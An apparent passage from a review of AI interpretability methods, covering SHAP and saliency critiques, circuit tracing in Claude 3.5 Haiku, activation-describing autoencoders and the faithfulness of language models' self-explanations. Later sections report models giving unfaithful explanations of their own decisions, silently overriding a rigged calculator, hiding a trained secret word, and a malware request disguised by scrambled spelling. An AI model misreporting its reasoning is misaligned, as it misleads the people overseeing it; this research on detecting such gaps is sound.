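| Good income, unflagged postcode | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The arithmetic is right, but the weights are easy to misread. The applicant in the first row might conclude from the +0.125 that a better income would help, but the flagged postcode is enough for a refusal at any income. In the second row the postcode has a negative weight, as though it helped the applicant, but the bank would refuse her wherever she lived.

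Correlated features cause more trouble, as with the bus route that always coincides with a flagged postcode but that the model does not use. If the route is added as a feature and the weights are recalculated for the applicant in the third row, the postcode and the route get 0.167 each, because knowing either one makes refusal certain. Lundberg and Lee let users simplify the calculation by treating features as independent. The route then correctly gets a weight of zero, but the model has to be run on combinations of postcode and bus route that could not occur.

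The exact calculation needs every subset of features, over a billion of them for 30 features, so SHAP normally estimates the weights from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's own fitting procedure will do this if a copy with s of its M pieces present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s pieces from M. In a ten-word text, a copy with one word left has a weight of 0.1, exactly as much as a copy with one word missing, while a copy with five words has about 0.001. SHAP therefore depends heavily on inputs that look nothing like the one it explains.

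### Randomising the network

Lundberg and Lee reported that SHAP's weights matched human intuition better than those of rival methods. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that is evidence of plausibility. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed tests of faithfulness that don't rely on human judgment. The paper examined saliency maps, most of which start from the gradient, a measure of how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly.

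The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer was random. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them, so that it learned no real connection between images and labels. Its maps were then compared with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

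The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps were also strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no network.

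Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, because the multiplication puts the image itself into the map. But the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person comparing the two maps by eye could easily mistake the one from the randomised network for a real explanation.

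Later work narrowed the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested responded to random weights, except those that alter gradients during backpropagation, such as guided backpropagation. A version of SHAP for deep networks was among the methods that responded. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their maps will look alike. Guided backpropagation passed the check on pictures built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label.

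That weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are faithful. The tests can only expose a method that ignores the network, and a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them. Researchers continue to use the tests as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image model.

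### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can learn from SHAP even when it is calculated perfectly. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the weights add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs.
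- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's weight depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME's standard form lacks the first.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little from its present value. She has to decide between two possibilities, for instance that the output rises or that it falls, and she sees only the weights. Let p₁ be her chance of recognising a rise and p₂ her chance of recognising a fall, each taken for the model that is hardest for her. The main theorem says that

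p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the weights is guaranteed to beat a coin.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about, as almost any training set does. It also assumes that, outside that range, the model could take any shape made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can.

An example with one feature shows why this holds. Let the applicant's value be 0 and the baseline, the point of comparison, be −1. Completeness fixes the weight at f(0) − f(−1). One model's output rises as the feature increases past 0, and another's falls. Away from 0, each model can still take values that make f(−1) equal f(0). The feature then gets a weight of zero in both models, although it affects their outputs near 0 in opposite directions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any weight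 and any two local behaviours. They object to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the survival results.

A worst case may not be typical, so they also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method to judge which direction a feature should move to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

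The theorems still allow several ways to learn how a feature affects the output. For a linear model, the weights show how the output will change. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and observe the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. By the paper's formula, five random trials would detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features together, the same confidence requires roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

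### Replies, and what has happened since

In SHAP's defence, Lundberg and Lee define it as dividing up the gap between this output and the average output, and the theorems don't show that it divides the gap wrongly. The weights in the loan table are right in that sense, but people use such weights to decide what to change, or to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the game being solved does not match the uses people have in mind, and advised against Shapley values except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

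Another response is to give weights to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reads the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that a list of weights fails for a very complicated model, which it considers unsurprising. It proves that separate weights also fail for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, then shows that one weight for the whole group can succeed. In the loan example, postcode and bus route would share one weight. The data can support a shared weight, but an applicant would still not learn which of the two the model uses.

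Two papers add to the problem of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof, written in Lean, that no ranking of collinear features (features that carry overlapping information) can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two networks trained on the same data may be equally accurate while one relies more on the first feature and the other on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that SHAP can give two features different weights even as one becomes a copy of the other. It also finds that SHAP meets three further conditions for reliability only under restrictive assumptions, such as a smooth model.

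The evidence supports using these weights to choose which features to test, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed. For example, LIME helped students notice that a classifier was detecting snow, and they could have confirmed this by editing the snow out of the images.

### Does a more correct explanation help?

Engineers work hard to make feature weights more faithful because they assume this will help users understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 200 people. The study used a simulated AI because nobody knows exactly how correct an explanation of a real network is. Each participant saw a wavy line that contained either a peak or a valley at a random place, hidden among random movements of similar size. The AI labeled peaks Class A and valleys Class B. A heatmap, drawn to look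 like the output of a feature-attribution method, highlighted the part of the line that mattered.

Some participants saw the highlighting in exactly the right place, while others saw it shifted sideways so that it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

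| Correctness of heatmap | Predictions that matched the AI | Participants who named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were clearly less accurate with 70% correct heatmaps than with 100% correct ones. At 85%, accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower than at 100%, but the comparison was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold somewhere above 70%. But people with 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

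The averages hide a split among the participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the real pattern. With heatmaps of 70% or 55%, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly. A correct heatmap shows readers where to look, but they still have to work out what to look for. Across the four groups, 23 participants never did, and described only the highlighting, not the line beneath it.

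People also judged their own understanding poorly. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% heatmaps, 37% still agreed, though their predictions were barely better than chance.

Every group received a heatmap, so the study can't show whether an explanation is useless or does harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) suggests that harm is possible. People learning to recognise architectural styles received correct answers with incorrect explanations from an AI, and afterwards they did worse on their own.

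### What readers do with weights and rules

Baer and colleagues could not explain why so many people were still guessing when shown a perfect heatmap. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied what people do when they read an explanation. They had small networks grade wine as high or low quality and sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six attributes for each task. They then imitated each network with two surrogate models, a weighted sum shown as a list of factors and a decision tree shown as a diagram of rules. The factors were the same for every input, whereas LIME and SHAP produce separate weights for each one.

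First, 24 undergraduates thought aloud while they predicted the network's answer, and then while they changed one attribute to reverse it. The researchers identified seven strategies that the students used.

| Strategy | Explanation | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the answer* | | |
| Approximate calculation | Weights | Multiplies the larger factors by their values and adds them up roughly |
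| Feature attribution | Weights | Skips the arithmetic and judges by which attributes look high and which way each one pushes |
| Tree traversal | Rules | Follows the thresholds down from the top |
| *Reversing the answer* | | |
| Inverse calculation | Weights | Works out the change needed in the total and divides it by one factor |
| Inverse feature attribution | Weights | Moves an influential attribute until the answer seems likely to flip |
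| Threshold crossing | Rules | Pushes one attribute past a threshold in the tree |
| Availability heuristic | Either | Repeats a change made in an earlier case |

From these they built CoXAM, a computer model of the reader. It stores each factor or threshold as a memory that fades with time and strengthens with use, so it sometimes fails to recall one. When it uses weights, it measures the strength of the evidence as

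e = |Σ w_r x_r| / Σ |w_r x_r|,

where w_r is a factor and x_r the value of that attribute. If three attributes contribute +5, +3 and −2, then e = 6/10. If they all push the same way, e is 1, and the simulated reader answers quickly and reliably. When they nearly cancel out, it is slow and makes mistakes.

CoXAM chooses the strategy with the highest value of

V = U − γT,

where U is the chance of a right answer, T is the expected time in seconds and γ is how much this reader minds spending a second. With γ at 0.01, saving two seconds is worth two percentage points of accuracy. For readers who saw both kinds of explanation for the wine, the model preferred following the tree, at 9.1 seconds, to judging by the weights, at 11.1 seconds, even though the weights were slightly more accurate.

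The main study had 340 participants, each of whom did 40 prediction trials and 40 reversal trials. The paper gives the total as 27,600 trials, although 340 times 80 is 27,200. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check on the explanations and did not take part, so the results describe people who could understand such explanations. Each participant saw weights, rules or a mixture, and the researchers hid the explanation in some trials to test what participants remembered.

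Rules worked better for the mushrooms. People predicted 78.7% of answers correctly with the rules in view and 65.6% with the weights in view. Weights worked better for the wine, but in the prediction task their advantage was significant only when the explanation was hidden, at 72.3% against 63.9%. People also reversed the wine network's answers 43.6% of the time with weights, compared with 26.8% with rules. The results probably differ because the wine attributes combine almost like a sum, while the mushroom attributes interact. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. In both tasks, rules were much harder to remember than to read, and hiding them reduced accuracy to 63.9%.

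The researchers had chosen cases so that each surrogate agreed with its network 90% of the time. Two explanations that were equally accurate by this measure therefore differed in how well they helped people predict the network. The reversal task also shows that this level of agreement guarantees little. In CoXAM's simulations, accuracy improved when the reader changed an attribute well beyond the point where the answer should have changed according to the explanation. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the surrogates' boundary between answers was in a substantially different place from the networks' boundary.

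CoXAM's average accuracy in each condition correlated with participants' at 0.91 for predicting answers and 0.72 for reversing them. The researchers had tuned the model to each person's responses in the same trials, so the match shows only that its strategies can account for what people did. Predicting how new people handle a new explanation would be a harder test. The model's diagnosis is still useful, because it attributed about 43% of reversal trials with rules to people repeating an earlier change, which was quick but less accurate than any other strategy. People who do this are no longer consulting the tree, so a more faithful one would not help them.

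CoXAM represents how people reason and what they remember of an explanation, but not what they believed before they saw it. For example, it cannot represent a forager's existing belief that brightly coloured mushrooms are poisonous. The researchers relabelled the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not draw on opinions about poisonous mushrooms or good wine, and Baer and colleagues chose meaningless lines for the same reason. Other methods do account for prior beliefs. Bayesian Teaching can derive saliency maps by simulating a learner, and selective explanations filter feature weights by what the user believes.

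## Circuit tracing: following a language model's computation inside the network

Circuit tracing tries to describe the steps between a network's input and its output, which LIME and SHAP can't show. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, presented the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

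### A readable copy of the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. The MLPs contain the neurons, which are often hard to label, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

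Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLPs' work with more readable parts, which they call features. Write x_ℓ for the model's internal state at layer ℓ. The activities of the features at that layer are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

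ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ,

where D_{k→ℓ} is another table of learned weights. A feature can therefore contribute to its own layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

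Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a surrogate that imitates the network's internal stages as well as its output. This substitution introduces the first errors. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer research model had the same first choice of next token as the original only half the time.

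To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back the transcoder's error at every layer and reusing the original model's attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

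### Drawing and testing the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected copy working on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs, and "error nodes" that stand for the corrections. The arrow from node s to node t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activity of s and w_{s→t} is the weight connecting the two. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from features for Texas, 0.9 from features for naming a capital and −0.3 from everything else. Its input is 1.8, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

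The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it to the nodes that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A researcher then groups similar features by hand.

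The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

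These interventions are a weaker test of the graph than they seem. The procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, so a feature's direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph. Only the knock-on effects and the final output can disagree with it. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to set features to negative values, because setting them to zero had too little effect.

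In a broader check on 20 prompts, the researchers compared the influence that the graphs predicted between pairs of features with the effect of removing one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the corrected copy and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences compounded through later layers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths together determine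 the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

The pair features work like a memorised addition table. The network needs them because a feature only adds up its inputs, so it cannot recognise a sum in one step. A "sum is 5" feature that read both digits directly would get the same combined input from 1+4 and 2+3 as from 1+3 and 2+4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If both correct pairs pushed the feature over its threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs would too.

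Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features to see whether the two paths were really separate.

| Features suppressed | What happened |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakened, the size path mostly survived, and the model answered 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The model answered 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakened and the last-digit path survived |
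| The pair "6 and 9" | Answers spread over a range of about five |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Answers spread more widely |

The answer 98 keeps the correct tens digit but ends in 8, like 9+9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, since the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights.

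The "6 and 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year as 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

Labels are rarely as easy to check as they are for addition, where the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they had only examples of text, they made many mistakes, such as labeling the "6 and 9" feature "the sum ends in 5". They expect labels to be much less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as why a model refuses a request.

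### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers think that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Many of the failures involve attention. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose "(B) 1945" from three options. The graph traced its "B" to a feature that is active just after "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

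Error nodes can hide just as much. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, though these can help explain an output. For example, Haiku sometimes invents a fact because something has switched off its features for being unable to answer.

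A more general objection is that a pruned graph depends on the researcher's choices, since the researcher picks the prompt, groups and labels the features, and decides which paths to include. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a maths problem". Lindsey and colleagues call their own diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

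They reply that they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, and they published the fuller graphs for readers to explore. Fixing the labels and groups first stops them from adjusting an explanation to fit the results, and their explanation of the Dallas example would have been weakened if the intervention had not made the model answer "Sacramento". But an incomplete explanation can still pass this test. The Dallas graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas, and a diagram without them would have passed too.

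### Putting activations into words

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs with the open-source program *circuit-tracer*, which works on any model that already has trained transcoders. It also lets users change features and see how the output changes. Other researchers have tried to do without graphs by training one language model to describe the activations of another, which are the lists of numbers the second model computes while processing each token.

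An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the text around an activation or answering questions about the instructions the other model received. The method in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) needs no labelled answers. An encoder reduces the activations to a few active concepts, and a decoder uses those concepts to predict the text that comes next.

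In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) dispense with the question as well. One model turns an activation h into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt version, ĥ, close to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

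1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To make the text readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about as it read a passage.

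The descriptions have already helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

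### Checking the descriptions

One way to check an activation oracle is to ask it about a fact planted in the model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tests whether oracles can recover a secret word from models trained to hold it without ever including it in their outputs. An oracle's answer comes with no measure of confidence. When the investigator could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave more correct answers and a better measure of confidence than the other methods tested.

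Many tests are easier to pass. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation alone, without activations, and that the descriptions often draw on information already in the describing model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, discussed in the first section, similarly found that tools for reading internal activity did no better than the transcript. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words.

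Autoencoder descriptions often make false claims about the text the model is reading. According to the critique *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 version's claims were correct 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens.

The critique also shows that good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder's claims are true. It compares two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. They explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, yet 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible. The first did badly too, and its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage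 of training. One possible reason they still reconstructed well is that both correctly quoted the last token of the text, which may carry much of the information needed. The experiment used a small model and little training data, so larger autoencoders may do better.

Interventions give stronger evidence. A description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a line of verse suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

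Nobody can directly check whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed when the situation did. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to seem more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed level for all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise.

Researchers can also use an attribution graph to check a description. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because an "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the calculator.

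### Who can read a graph

A pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing it takes more time. Learning the software takes longer. Written descriptions are much easier to read, but they only cover what an activation contains at one point and can't show how the network got from one step to the next.

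Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses the view that faithful explanations of complex systems inevitably become too complex to use. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. His reply is encouraging for specialists with time to spend, but for everyone else the sceptics have a point, since Lindsey and colleagues themselves think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

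A non-specialist therefore has to rely on someone else's selection. Even the two-path account of 36+59 leaves out a third path, of medium precision, which Ameisen and colleagues drew between the other two. A short account for a schoolteacher could drop that path, the pair features, the error nodes and everything that only marks the prompt as arithmetic. It should keep that the model works out the size and the last digit separately, because the teacher probably assumes that the model carries the one. A teacher who assumes this would watch for forgotten carries, such as an answer of 85, whereas the graph suggests watching for answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit, like the 98 and 91 that the interventions produced.

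## Self-explanations: how well language models describe their own decisions

When asked, a language model will explain in words why it responded as it did. People need no special tools to get this self-explanation and no training to read it, but it can be false. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one in a sum that it had worked out another way.

Researchers first tested self-explanations by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user's teacher favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. This method exposed many unfaithful explanations, but it works only when the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models increasingly resist such hints, so the test applies to fewer cases. Hint tests also detect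 only failures, so they can't show how much a reader learns from a partly correct explanation.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A model such as GPT-5.2 reads a case, for example a patient's details, chooses one of two answers and explains its choice.
2. The researchers pick a second case that differs slightly from the first.
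3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case, GPT-5.2's answer and the second case. It predicts what GPT-5.2 will answer in the second case.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
5. GPT-5.2 answers the second case, and the researchers score both predictions.

Write A₀ for the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ for its accuracy with them. The normalised simulatability gain, or NSG, is

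NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For GPT-5.2, A₀ was 0.7250 and A₁ was 0.8205, so NSG = 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 0.347. The explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means the predictors did better without them.

The division accounts for how much accuracy could have improved. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points and those from Gemini 3 Flash by 7.8. But the predictors already predicted Flash's behaviour more accurately without explanations, so Flash's explanations removed a larger share of the errors, 30.8% against 28.4%.

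The second case has to be realistic. Some earlier tests inserted random words, and others changed one detail at a time, which can produce nonsense. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method on a patient in her sixties who had gone through menopause after 40, it produced a patient in her thirties who had also gone through menopause after 40. They therefore used existing tables of data to find pairs of cases that differed in at most two details. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. A program generated the scenarios for the seventh, which covered moral dilemmas facing self-driving cars. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

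The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used five models as predictors (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one.

### What the explanations were worth

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table's last column gives the share of explanations that left all five predictors wrong.

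| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
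| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, though it is far smaller than the commercial models. Letting a model reason longer also made little difference.

The subject mattered more. Averaged over all models, NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a reader would have predicted that model's answers better by ignoring its explanations.

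Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal predictor that knows a model's most likely answer to every question. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations achieved less than half of what was possible.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations helped the predictors more when the model reported high confidence, raising their accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But the answers themselves were less accurate with high confidence (57% correct) than with low confidence (68%).

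### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

A model's own explanations helped a predictor more than another model's did in all five model families Mayne and colleagues tested, even when the other model was stronger. To check whether any sensible explanation would help as much, they replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The advantage of self-explanations ranged from 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

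One of the employment cases shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had joined recently, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's second answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

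Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of a model's advantage in explaining itself may come from private reasoning it wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models do no such reasoning and still had a small advantage. The result is convincing but modest, since explanations borrowed from other models achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of the models' own explanations. Perhaps models trained on similar text judge by similar criteria, so one can often guess another's reasons.

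### Explanations that mislead

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can go straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It noted that four people would die either way and wrote that keeping to the current path "is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Its stated principle predicts that it would go straight both times, whereas a preference for sparing women would predict both of its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

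For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every predictor guessed wrong after reading the explanation. This may overstate the harm, because the count can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. Hidden prejudice does not seem to be the usual cause. In the income dataset, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer dataset, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated facts relevant to the task.

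NSG measures how much a reader gains from an explanation, but not which reason is missing from it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) designed a test to identify the missing reason. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, citing traits, skills and age. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

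Their method gives every concept in a question two scores. The causal effect measures how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

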